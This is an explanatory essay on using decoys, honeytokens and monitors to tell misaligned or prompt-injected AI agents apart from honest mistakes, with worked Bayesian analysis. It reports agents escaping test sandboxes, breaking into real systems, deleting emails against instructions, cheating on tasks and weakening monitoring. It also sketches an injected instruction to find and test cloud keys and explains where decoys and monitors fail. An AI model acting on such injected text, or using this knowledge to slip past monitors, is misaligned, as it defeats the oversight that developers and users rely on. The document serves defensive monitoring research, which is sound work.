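# Which AI agent behaviours are near-conclusive evidence of misalignment or compromise

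## AI agents, decoys and alarms

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools to run commands, read and edit files, and send requests over a network. The companies that run agents watch them for signs that something has gone wrong. Most signs only raise or lower suspicion, but companies often treat a few as proof, such as an agent using a password planted as a trap. Which actions deserve that treatment, and what each would prove, is still an open question.

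Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The test checks that a program can upload a report to cloud storage, and it fails with an "access denied" message. The agent reads the test and the code, searches the machine for configuration, and opens a file outside the project that holds a cloud access key (a string of characters that a program uses to log in, much as a person uses a username and password). It then runs a command with that key. The key is a fake that the company's security team planted months ago. It gives access to nothing, and any attempt to use it sets off an alarm.

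From the alarm alone, the recipient can conclude only that the agent used a key nobody had given it. The agent may have been pursuing a goal of its own, obeying a stranger, mistaking the key for one of the project's, or trying too hard to get the test to pass. The right response depends on the explanation. The first would call for withdrawing the model, and the second for looking for an attacker. If a confusing file name caused the agent's mistake, little more is needed than tidying the folder.

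### What an agent can reach, and what it leaves behind

The agent could open that file because an agent on a developer's machine usually runs with the developer's own permissions, though its task might need only a hundredth of that access. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, an essay by a network-security engineer, lists what these permissions cover: every file in the project, the environment variables (settings that programs pass to one another, often including passwords), and the hidden folders that normally hold keys for cloud accounts and remote servers.

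A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which execute the model's actions and restrict both the code it can run and its effects on the outside world. For some tasks OpenAI also turns off internet access. Even then, it used to give models access to one internal service, from which they could install software packages. Some access of this kind is hard to avoid, since an agent that can't install anything is not much use for software work.

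An agent normally leaves a log of what it does. When OpenAI reviewed its models' past behaviour, it examined their chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), their actions and their final outputs. In the case of the failing test, the log would hold the developer's request, the agent's reasoning about where credentials might be, each command with its result, and the closing message to the developer. The reasoning bears most directly on why the agent tried the key, but not every observer has access to it. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that an agent following instructions and one that has gone rogue look the same to a monitoring system that records only requests between programs. The decoy's own alarm contains even less, perhaps the time, the network the request came from and the software that sent it.

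### Four explanations for one alarm

Misalignment means that the agent's own dispositions lead it to act against what its developers or users want, whether or not an outsider is involved. If misalignment is the explanation, the agent tries the key because access to the company's cloud account would serve some goal that nobody gave it, and the failing test is an excuse to look.

Compromise means that an outside party is steering the agent. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. For example, the help file of a software library the project uses might contain a line telling any AI agent to look for cloud keys and check which ones work. An agent that follows such a line may have ordinary dispositions, apart from being too trusting. *Honeypots for AI Agents* uses "compromised" only when someone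 has tampered with the model or the software around it, and says that an injected agent is not compromised because it is only following instructions. The wider sense, which includes injection, is more useful to someone reading an alarm, since in both cases a third party has chosen the goal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction between attacks on agents by malicious actors and accidental harm from misaligned actions.

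An agent makes an honest error when it pursues a legitimate aim while acting on a false belief. Suppose the file has a name like "test-config" and the agent takes the key, believing it is the one the test should use. The cause of such an error can be mundane. TMTPost (2026) reported that in January a space in a folder's path led Google's Antigravity agent to misjudge its target while cleaning up a developer's project, with irreversible losses. Such errors can also be serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that broke into real companies' systems after being told they were in a simulation.

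The remaining possibility is an overeager action, an unauthorised action taken to complete a legitimate task. The agent has good reason to think that the key lies outside its task, but uses it because the test won't pass without one. Agents do overstep clear instructions. TMTPost also recounts how Summer Yue, who directs alignment work in Meta's superintelligence team, told an agent to confirm before acting and watched it delete more than 200 emails. Her instruction makes it clear that the deletions were unauthorised, but not why the agent made them.

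The line between overeagerness and misalignment is blurry, because an agent that habitually oversteps has a disposition its users do not want. OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line differently. OpenAI calls its models' behaviour misaligned, even though a main driver was that they were trying to score well on assigned tasks by cheating. Anthropic judged its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, while granting that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. The distinction still matters in practice, because an overeager agent should have no further use for the cloud account once the test passes, whereas an agent that sought the account for its own ends has no reason to stop there.

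All four stories can produce exactly the same line in the log.

### Decoys before AI agents

A decoy is a fake file, tool, account or server placed so that contact with it raises an alarm. The event that sets off the alarm is called the trigger. The idea dates from at least 1976, when a US government glossary defined "entrapment" as deliberately planting apparent flaws in a system to detect attempts at penetration or confuse the intruder. Spitzner's *Honeypots* (2003) credits two later works with introducing the concepts. They are Cliff Stoll's 1989 book *The Cuckoo's Egg*, about his pursuit of a German hacker whom he tracked with planted files, and a paper by Bill Cheswick of Bell Laboratories, who in 1991 caught an intruder trying to obtain a password file, built a confined environment around him and watched him for months. Security people came to call such a system a honeypot. According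 to Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, the standard security control for these devices has since changed its title from "Honeypots" to the broader "Decoys".

A decoy can also be a piece of data, such as a fake password, and is then called a honeytoken. The cloud key in the opening case is an example. Augusto Paes de Barros used the word in February 2003 on a mailing list about intrusion detection. The same day, Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, passed it on to a list about honeypots, explaining it as documents, spreadsheets or web pages "that no one should be touching".

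Spitzner developed the idea that July in a paper hosted by Symantec (2003). His main example is a hospital where hundreds of employees have authorised access to a database of thousands or even millions of patient records. It is very hard to specify who may open which record, and to catch every breach without raising many false alarms. So the hospital adds a record for an invented patient called John F. Kennedy. No doctor is treating him, and a curious employee will notice the name. Anyone who opens the record has "most likely" broken the privacy rules.

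Spitzner does not keep to this hedge consistently. A paragraph later, on fake credit card numbers in a database, he writes that if anyone accesses them "you know someone is violating system security". Later he allows that an employee who copies a planted document may be merely confused, and he recommends other tools to establish intent. The founding paper therefore contains both a strong and a weak reading of a decoy's alarm. On the weak reading, the hospital learns from the alarm whom to talk to.

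Ten years later Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, gave the idea a more exact form. Their worry was the theft of password files. A website normally stores a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, but a thief who takes the file can often recover the originals by trying huge numbers of guesses, and then log in as the user without anyone noticing. Juels and Rivest proposed to store, say, 20 passwords for each user, of which one is real and 19 are invented "honeywords". A separate, hardened server, the honeychecker, keeps just one small number per user: the position of the real password in the list. The thief who has recovered all 20 must now pick. If the false ones look as plausible as the true one, then with *k* passwords on the list

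- the chance of picking the real password is 1/*k*, or 5% for *k* = 20;
- the chance of submitting a honeyword, and so setting off the alarm, is (*k* − 1)/*k*, or 95%.

The design also has to guard against false alarms from honest users, who don't know that honeywords exist but might type one by accident, particularly if the honeywords are variants of the real password with different final digits. Juels and Rivest suggest choosing three-digit endings that differ from one another by multiples of 13. Mistyping one digit or swapping two neighbouring ones never changes a number by a multiple of 13, so the system treats these slips as ordinary wrong passwords and doesn't raise the alarm. With some ways of making honeywords, a person who already knows a user's password has a fair chance of guessing a honeyword and setting off the alarm on purpose. The scheme Juels and Rivest recommend makes this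 much harder.

Honeywords are a good model for designing a strong trigger. Juels and Rivest considered how an innocent person might touch the decoy and designed the system to prevent it, rather than assuming that innocent people would stay away.

Most uses of decoys have relied on a simpler argument, that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy, so anyone who does is an intruder. *Honeypots for AI Agents* applies this argument to AI. It describes the false-positive rate of classic network decoys as "near zero", but acknowledges that a well-behaved agent may collect credential files while only reading for context.

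Today's fake cloud keys descend directly from all this. Canarytokens, a service the essay describes, creates a real user account on Amazon's cloud and monitors Amazon's activity records for any use of that account's key, so the alarm arrives some minutes late. Snare, a newer tool built with AI agents in mind, raises the alarm on the machine itself, before any request goes out. It covers 18 types of credential, including keys for AI companies' services.

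Defenders have also used decoys against AI agents that attack from outside. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a study from the USENIX security conference, used honeytokens and other traps to protect 11 practice machines, and the defences worked on all of them. Those agents are intruders from the start, so the classic argument applies almost unchanged. The coding agent with the failing test differs because somebody gave it access.

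AI researchers use "honeypot" in a second sense. *AutoHoney* uses the term for realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal, which it places in real codebases to measure how readily a model takes them. A fake key can serve as either kind of honeypot, but the same event helps answer different questions in a test of a model's propensities and in an alarm in daily use.

### Verdicts and scores

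Verdict-style monitoring treats a named event as a violation and often stops the agent when it occurs. The honeychecker works this way. It compares the position of the submitted password with the number it holds. The result is either a match or a mismatch, and a mismatch can raise an alarm at once. Depending on the policy, the website may then lock the account or even shut down the whole system.

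Score-style monitoring rates how suspicious an agent's behaviour is and compares the rating with a threshold before anyone acts. For example, a second model might read the coding agent's log and rate it from 0 to 100. To use invented numbers, opening the file might score 15 and trying the key 60. If the agent then sent data to an unknown address, the score might reach 95, and a person would review anything above 70. The closest real counterparts are the monitors that OpenAI runs over its models' chains of thought. OpenAI writes of improving their recall, meaning the share of bad behaviour they catch, which suggests that it expects them to miss some cases.

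The two approaches could easily lead to different outcomes on the log of the failing test. The verdict rule stops the agent as soon as it tries the key, while the scoring monitor gives a score of 60 and lets the agent continue.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Decoys were long a minor matter even within computer security. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, recalls several waves of enthusiasm for them that faded because security teams saw them as an optional extra. He thinks AI is behind the present revival, partly because of the agents that employees use, which a Microsoft executive has called overprivileged insiders. These agents now work for hours with real credentials. *Honeypots for AI Agents* describes background tasks that may run to hundreds of actions nobody reviews, and users who tire of approval requests and approve them without reading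 them.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found three cases of its own and later a fourth, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. By September, Meta and Google had also had incidents, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

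Such events are rare among the sessions a laboratory has to watch. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs to find its first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Nobody can read that many logs closely, so laboratories need a rule for picking out the few that matter. Staff also need to understand what the behaviour means when they see it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but the people who led the response to a related security incident in early July did not know what that behaviour meant.

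## How strong evidence must be before it is near-conclusive

How worrying a suspicious behaviour should be depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of sessions (runs of an agent on one task) in which something is wrong. Sensitivity is the probability that the behaviour appears when something is wrong, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it appears when nothing is wrong.

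Sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form with this ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 equals odds of 1 to 999. *Clinical classification in low back pain*, a review of physical examinations, gives the example of a patient with a 30% chance of a disorder, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A positive finding with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.86, a probability of 46%.

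Suppose something is wrong in one session in 1,000, and agents in those sessions use the planted cloud key half the time. Suppose also that a healthy agent uses it once in 1,000 sessions. These invented numbers give a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.001, or 500, which raises the odds that something is wrong from 1:999 to about 1:2. That is a 33% chance, so most of these alarms would still be false.

When evidence is very strong, the reason is nearly always a tiny false-positive rate. Better sensitivity could at most double the likelihood ratio here, because agents already use the key in half of bad sessions. Lowering the false-positive rate can raise the ratio without limit. If a healthy agent used the key once in 100,000 sessions, the ratio would be 50,000 and the probability 98%.

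Strong and weak evidence therefore lie on one scale, and different fields set very different thresholds on it. The back-pain review counts a finding as useful if its ratio is at least 2. *Sense and sensibility*, a paper on statistical quality control, gives the medical convention that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence. A ratio of 10 would raise a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1%. Raising the same base rate to 99% would take a ratio of 99 × 999, or 98,901.

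Evidence is near-conclusive when its likelihood ratio is high enough to leave little doubt at any realistic base rate. Realistic base rates vary with the behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents, reports severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions in one public dataset. In these sessions, the agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. Anthropic searched for agents that had broken into real systems and found about one such run in 23,500. The same likelihood ratio would leave much more doubt at the second base rate than at the first.

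### Smoking guns, hoops and measles

Political scientists use Stephen Van Evera's distinction between "smoking gun" and "hoop" tests when they try to explain single historical events. A smoking gun in a suspect's hand is strong evidence of guilt, but most murderers are never seen with one, so its absence proves little. A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to remain plausible. A suspect who was in another city at the time of the murder fails it, but having been in town is only weak evidence of guilt because many other people were there too.

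Humphreys and Jacobs translate the two tests into probabilities in *Mixing Methods*. Early accounts treated a smoking gun as evidence that never appears when the hypothesis is false (a false-positive rate of zero), so finding it would prove the hypothesis. They treated a hoop as evidence that always appears when the hypothesis is true (a sensitivity of 100%), so its absence would disprove the hypothesis.

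*Process Tracing with Bayes* (Bennett, 2014) rejects the terms "necessary" for passing a hoop test and "sufficient" for passing a smoking-gun test, which Bennett had used himself. He now thinks both words are too categorical, because some evidence is always out of reach, the available evidence may contain measurement errors, and another explanation may fit better. In his worked example of a smoking gun, the evidence is only four times as likely to turn up if the explanation is true (20%) as if it is false (5%). Finding it raises the explanation's probability from 40% to 73%, while looking and not finding it lowers the probability only to 36%.

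A decoy's alarm is a smoking gun in this sense. The absence of an alarm is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, because a misaligned agent may never come across the fake key, or may want something the key would not help it get. Whether the agent read anything from outside before it acted is a hoop test for prompt injection, because the injected instruction must be in something the agent read. If a complete log shows that the agent read only the developer's request and files the developer wrote, injection is close to ruled out. If the log shows that it read a web page or a library's help file, this is only weak evidence of injection, because almost every agent reads such things.

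Humphreys and Jacobs also warn that, although innocent people are rarely seen holding smoking guns after a murder, nearly everyone seen holding one will be innocent if nearly everyone under observation is innocent. This warning applies directly to alarms.

Doctors call a sign pathognomonic if it occurs in only one disease, so that finding it settles the diagnosis. The classic example is Koplik spots, tiny bluish-white specks on the inside of the cheek, which Henry Koplik described in 1896 as a sign of measles. Williams (1900), in *Note on a Pre-Exanthematous Sign of Measles*, relayed Koplik's claim that the spots appear in every case and are "absolutely pathognomonic", and added that the sign would be valuable if the claim held up.

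Koplik spots proved to be fairly weak evidence of measles. *The Association Between Documentation of Koplik Spots and Laboratory Diagnosis of Measles* (Kimura, Shirabe and colleagues, 2019) compared doctors' reports of the spots with virus tests on 3,023 patients in Japan with measles or suspected measles. Of the 421 patients who had the measles virus, 202 had the spots, a sensitivity of 48%. Of the other 2,602 patients, 515 also had the spots, a false-positive rate of about 20%, and many of those 515 had rubella. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 2.4, and in this group, seeing the spots raised the probability of measles from 14% to 28%.

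There were no photographs, so some doctors may have mistaken other specks for Koplik spots. If so, real Koplik spots might be as specific to measles as Koplik thought. But a diagnosis has to rely on what the doctor believes he or she saw, so such mistakes would still make a reported sighting weaker evidence.

Koplik's claim could have held up in a different set of patients. *An evaluation of the clinical features of measles virus infection for diagnosis*, a study of children in a low-resource setting, found a specificity of 100%, because every child with the spots had antibodies to measles. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who lack the sign, or one minus the false-positive rate. Medical students learn the rule "SPIN", that a positive result on a specific test rules the disease in. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical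 testing*, object that specificity and sensitivity describe how often a test is right about people whose condition is already known, whereas a doctor needs the chance of disease given the result.

### The base-rate problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem well before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small office with about two dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. About 20 in a million records therefore contain traces of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

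If this office had a detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share of alarms that are real would fall only from 66% to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rose to one in 1,000, that share would fall to about 2%, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what such systems can do. He also expected that the person responsible for security would soon learn to ignore the alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate every one.

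Axelsson doubted that any existing method could reach one false alarm in 100,000 while catching most intrusions. He urged designers to avoid any rule with "even a remote chance of triggering" on harmless activity, including activity nobody has thought of yet. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in the field still don't clearly understand what a low false-alarm rate is.

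Part of the confusion is about units. Axelsson's rates are per log record, while the base rates above are per session, and an agent may take 300 actions in a session. If a rule misfires on one harmless action in 100,000, and the misfires are spread evenly, it will go off in about one harmless session in 330. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 sessions, false alarms would outnumber real ones three to one.

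Decoys appeal to defenders because their false-positive rate is supposed to be too low for this to matter. Researchers have begun to measure whether that is true for AI agents.

### AgentShield's 485 clean runs

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, built a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls before the call runs. It has three layers:

- three fake tools, listed beside the agent's real ones under names such as "exfiltrate data to attacker server";
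- five fake credentials, including a password and a database login, planted in the agent's environment;
- an allowlist of approved values, so that the agent can send money only to known accounts and email only to known domains.

The system raises an alarm if the agent calls a fake tool, passes a fake credential to any tool, or uses a value missing from the list. Rassul and Rashid tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work and injects instructions into what the agent reads.

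Rassul and Rashid tested for false alarms by running all 97 of the benchmark's ordinary tasks five times each with no attack present. AgentShield raised no alarms in these 485 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to 0.79% for the false-positive rate. All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When they attacked the same model, 129 attacks succeeded and AgentShield caught 117 of them, a sensitivity of 90.7%. It also caught all 125 successful attacks on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, but they did not test for false alarms on that model.

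Even with 91% detection and no observed false alarms, an alarm may not be near-conclusive evidence of compromise. If the false-positive rate is at the top of its interval, the likelihood ratio is 0.907/0.0079, or about 115. An alarm would then mean about a 10% chance of compromise if one session in 1,000 is compromised, or about 54% if one in 100 is.

Even those figures come mostly from the allowlist rather than the decoys. On GPT-4o-mini the allowlist fired 120 times and the fake tools 15 times. (The overall detection rate implies about 182 alarms, more than these add up to, so the exact split is unclear.) An allowlist alarm is much weaker evidence than a decoy alarm, because a healthy agent will trigger one whenever a user asks it to pay someone who isn't on the list, such as a new plumber. Rassul and Rashid describe the false-positive risk of the fake tools as "structurally low", because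 no legitimate task calls for them, and the allowlist's lack of false positives as an empirical finding that depends on how complete the list is.

The fake tools alone look like weaker evidence. They raised 15 alarms, so they caught at most 12% of the 129 successful attacks. With the same upper bound on false alarms, their likelihood ratio is about 15. The fake credentials, the layer most like the planted cloud key, never fired in the standard tests, because the benchmark's agents work through tools and do not browse the files where such credentials would be. They did catch attacks written specifically to steal credentials. But their lack of false alarms does not show how often a coding agent that routinely reads configuration files would set them off, because the harmless agents in the test had no opportunity to trigger them by mistake.

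Repetition also makes the sample look larger than it is. The confidence interval treats the 485 runs as independent, but they are 97 tasks run five times each. An agent that doesn't need a fake tool to book a hotel once probably won't need one to book the same hotel again. In the extreme case where repeats add nothing, the sample is 97, the upper bound rises to 3.8%, and the likelihood ratio for the whole system drops to about 24. The correct figures lie between these and the ones based on 485 independent runs. More repeats would not settle where, because the uncertainty that matters is about tasks outside the benchmark.

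### How many clean runs would be enough

If *n* independent runs produce no events, the upper 95% limit on the event's rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for medical trials of more than 30 people in which nobody suffered a given side effect. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a rate above 3/*n* would produce a clean record less than about 5% of the time. For 485 runs the rule gives an upper limit of 0.62%, slightly below Rassul and Rashid's 0.79%, because they used a different interval.

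One can also work backwards from the desired certainty to the amount of testing needed to reach it. The table uses AgentShield's sensitivity of 90.7% throughout.

| Base rate | Probability after an alarm, if the false-positive rate is 0.79% | False-positive rate needed for 99% | Clean runs needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 70% | 1 in 5,350 | 16,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 54% | 1 in 10,800 | 32,400 |
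| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 109,000 | 327,000 |
| 1 in 23,500 | 0.5% | 1 in 2.6 million | 7.7 million |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, testing would have to cover about 327,000 harmless sessions, each on a different task, without a false alarm. Someone would also have to confirm that the sessions were harmless. A large laboratory could perhaps collect that many sessions, but a company that planted its decoys last month could not. If the company changed its model, it would have some reason to start again.

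The true false-positive rate may be much lower than the upper limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, acknowledges that the rule of three can overstate the frequency of side effects that have not been observed. A less strict calculation starts by treating every false-positive rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After 485 independent clean runs, the chance of a false alarm in the next harmless run is then 1 in 487. The likelihood ratio rises to about 440, and the 10% in the table becomes 31%, which is still far from conclusive.

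A detector that produces no false positives on a small sample can still produce them on other data. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a tool that looks for prompt injection in text. One of its detectors added no false positives on 56 harmless prompts from one public dataset. On 339 harmless prompts from another, chosen because they resemble attacks, it added ten, raising the tool's false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%. The first result had not ruled this out, since by the rule of three, 56 clean results are compatible with a rate as high as 5.4%.

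Several weaker signs could in principle provide as much evidence as one strong sign, because the likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply. Two independent signs with ratios of 315 each would be enough to reach 99% from a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The difficulty is finding signs that are independent. Bennett points out that evidence wholly determined by other evidence adds nothing to it. For example, an agent that uses the planted key must have read it first, so once we know that it used the key, learning that it opened the file adds almost nothing.

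### What an argument can add, and how it fails

Testing alone seldom supports the claim that a decoy has no false positives. People who make the claim usually argue that benign agents cannot trigger the decoy. Munirathinam treats any call to a fake tool as a confirmed injection, with perfect precision, reasoning that no harmless path leads to such a call. The detector has 20 unit tests, which check that the code works as intended, but no benchmark results yet, so the claim of perfect precision rests entirely on that reasoning.

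A good argument can justify confidence without hundreds of thousands of trials, but some arguments are stronger than others. Juels and Rivest spaced their decoy passwords so that mistyping one digit of a real password could not produce a decoy, which rules out a specific innocent mistake. The argument that "no legitimate task needs this tool" is weaker, because an agent may use the tool without a good reason.

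The argument for AgentShield's fake tools might fail because an agent could call one for a harmless reason. One is named "system admin console", and an agent with a real administrative job might well try it. A user might also ask the agent to check that every tool works. In Rassul and Rashid's own tests, some attacks included a warning that a certain tool was a trap and should be left alone, and the agents called the fake tools 87 times anyway. Those calls were not false alarms, since the sessions contained attacks. But they suggest that merely mentioning a tool can lead an agent to call it, and a harmless document might mention one too.

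A sound argument can stop being sound when the environment changes. For example, if an employee copies the fake cloud key into a real configuration file, every healthy agent that later runs the program will use it.

An alarm can also be wrong about what happened. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, separates the evidence from the report of it. It defines a "lie factor" as the chance of a report when the event did not occur, divided by the chance of a report when it did. For example, a logging system might wrongly attribute a backup program's use of the key to a healthy agent that never used it. Such false reports limit the strength of the alarm as evidence. With a lie factor of 1 in 1,000, the alarm's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000, however damning the act would be if it had occurred.

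Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for such failures. They were concerned with reports that put the risk of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure is really the probability of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Writing *X* for the event and *A* for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

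Suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The same calculation applies to a claim that something is impossible, because the risk is zero only if the argument for that claim is sound.

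Suppose a security team is 99% sure of its argument that healthy agents cannot touch a decoy. If the argument is sound, the false-positive rate (the share of harmless sessions that raise an alarm) is zero. Suppose also that healthy agents would touch the decoy in one session in ten if the argument is flawed. The overall false-positive rate is then 1% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000. With AgentShield's sensitivity and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability that something is wrong after an alarm is 48%.

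A team that is 99% sure of its argument should be much less sure of it after an alarm, because the alarm is also evidence that the argument is flawed. A flaw was unlikely beforehand, but so was a compromised agent, and either could have set off the decoy. One alarm raises the probability that the argument is flawed from 1% to 53%.

A second alarm can weaken the evidence that the first session was compromised. If the next session also touches the decoy, the probability of a flaw rises to 99%, and the chance that the first session was compromised falls from 48% to under 2%. Agents running on the same model share habits, so if one healthy agent touches a decoy by mistake, others are likely to do the same. These figures assume that sessions are compromised independently. A single attacker who targets many sessions at once would also produce a run of alarms, so a team can't simply dismiss a run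 as a flaw.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) finds the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. The suspect starts with a 50% chance of guilt, and a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. The line-up also has a 1% chance of being biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Because of that 1% chance, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. After a certain point, each further witness who agrees lowers the probability, because unanimity among so many witnesses is more likely if the line-up is biased. The paper cites a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if every judge condemned him.

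The ceiling is lower when a flaw would do more damage to the argument. In the security team's case, the probability after a first alarm would be 90% instead of 48% if a flaw in the argument meant that healthy agents touched the decoy in one session in 100 rather than one in ten. A 1% chance that the argument is flawed is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Arguments about what AI agents would never do have usually been checked less than published papers.

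Ord and colleagues suggest finding a second, independent argument, so that the risk returns only if both fail. Clean runs can also help, and far fewer are needed when there is already a decent argument. If that argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the base rate is 1 in 1,000, an alarm indicates misalignment or compromise with 99% probability as long as healthy agents would touch the decoy in no more than one session in 1,090 even when the argument is wrong. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,270 clean runs, compared with 327,000 without the argument. The runs must be ones in which a flaw could show up. For a planted cloud key, this means agents with wide access to files, working on tasks that require them to look for credentials.

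## Contact with decoys and planted secrets

In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first guidance on decoys, aimed at operators of critical infrastructure such as waterworks. CISA defines a honeytoken as planted data with no legitimate business use, and says that "any interaction strongly suggests malicious or otherwise unauthorized activity" (Starks 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*).

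"Strongly suggests" is a sensible hedge, but "any interaction" covers acts that differ greatly in how strong they are as evidence. An agent can see a decoy's name, read its contents, repeat the secret, use it, or send it to someone. Each of these acts has some possible innocent explanations.

| Contact | With the planted cloud key | Innocent explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | The file's name appears when the agent lists a folder | Almost any task, since agents look around before they start |
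| Reading | The agent opens the file, or a search prints a line from it | A broad search, or a decoy that sits among real settings |
| Repeating | The key turns up in a message, a new file or the agent's reasoning | A warning to the user about an exposed key, or a copy of a whole configuration file |
| Using | The agent runs a command that logs in with the key | A belief that the key belongs to the project, or a request to check which keys still work |
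| Sending | The key leaves the company's systems | A backup or bug report that includes the whole folder |

Repeating a planted key is hard to interpret because an especially careful agent that finds a key in an odd place tells the developer, quoting enough of the key to identify it. A detector that only searches for the string can't distinguish this from an agent noting the key down for later use.

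When a model runs on another company's servers, everything the agent reads is sent to those servers in the next prompt, so an agent that reads a planted key also sends it out. An alarm for sending the key is therefore useful only if it covers destinations other than those servers. If the key went to an address that appears nowhere in the task, the main innocent explanation left is a bulk transfer, and the log should show whether the key went alone or among thousands of files.

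How strongly each grade of contact counts as evidence also depends on where the defender puts the decoy. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests putting a fake cloud key either in a separate backup file or in an extra "backup" profile inside the real credentials file. An agent that reads the key in the separate file has at least chosen to open that file. If the key is in the real file, every agent that looks up its own credentials also reads the decoy, so only using or sending the fake key counts as evidence.

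### A decoy tool server

Decoy tools make it easier to distinguish an agent that finds a decoy from one that chooses to use it. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and keep a list of tool servers in a configuration file. In Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, the defender adds an entry called "vault" to that file. The entry points to a fake server with two tools, one for reading secrets and one for querying a production database.

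The server sends a separate alert when a visitor connects, asks for the list of tools, or calls a tool. A request for the list shows that someone is exploring. A call shows more, because the visitor has picked a tool and filled in details such as which secret to fetch. If the visitor asks for a secret, the server can return a fake cloud key that triggers another alert when used.

Zeltser describes a call as "intent", but for an AI agent "choice" is a safer word. A call shows that the agent selected this tool and these arguments, but its reason may be ordinary. If a user asks how many orders came in yesterday, an agent might reasonably call a tool described as querying the production database. The arguments help show whether the call serves that request. A query that counts yesterday's orders does, but one for administrators' email addresses does not.

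Listing deserves no weight at all when the defender puts the decoy in front of every agent, as AgentShield does with its fake tools.

### The argument from no legitimate use

FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, illustrates the usual case for decoys with two employee accounts. If defenders see unusual activity on the account of Smith, a real employee, they have to investigate whether it is a breach. But any activity on the account of Jones, a fictitious employee, "indicates a breach", so they can respond at once.

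Applied to an AI agent, this argument needs four premises:

1. The decoy has no legitimate use.
2. A well-behaved agent working on its task will not come into contact with the decoy.
3. The contact was the agent's own act.
4. The record identifies the right agent.

A false alarm can occur if any one of these premises fails. When failures are rare, the false-positive rate is therefore roughly the sum of the premises' failure rates, and the largest dominates. Suppose healthy agents use a planted key by mistake in one session in 100,000, but a backup program uses it once in 2,000 sessions and the alarm attributes that use to the agent. The false-positive rate is then about 1 in 2,000, and training the agent to be more careful would barely reduce it.

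Defenders tend to argue that a decoy has no legitimate use and assume that nobody will therefore find it by accident. This is fairly safe for Jones's account, because no employee is likely to come across his password at work. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, makes the same assumption when it defines honeytokens as "not visible to normal users". The assumption is less safe for an agent that can search a developer's entire disk, because it sees much that normal users never see.

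### When a decoy has a use after all

A user may ask an agent to find every exposed key on a machine and check which ones still work. An agent that does this properly will find the planted key and try it, which sets off the alarm. Someone who sees the alarm but not the user's request could not tell this session from a theft.

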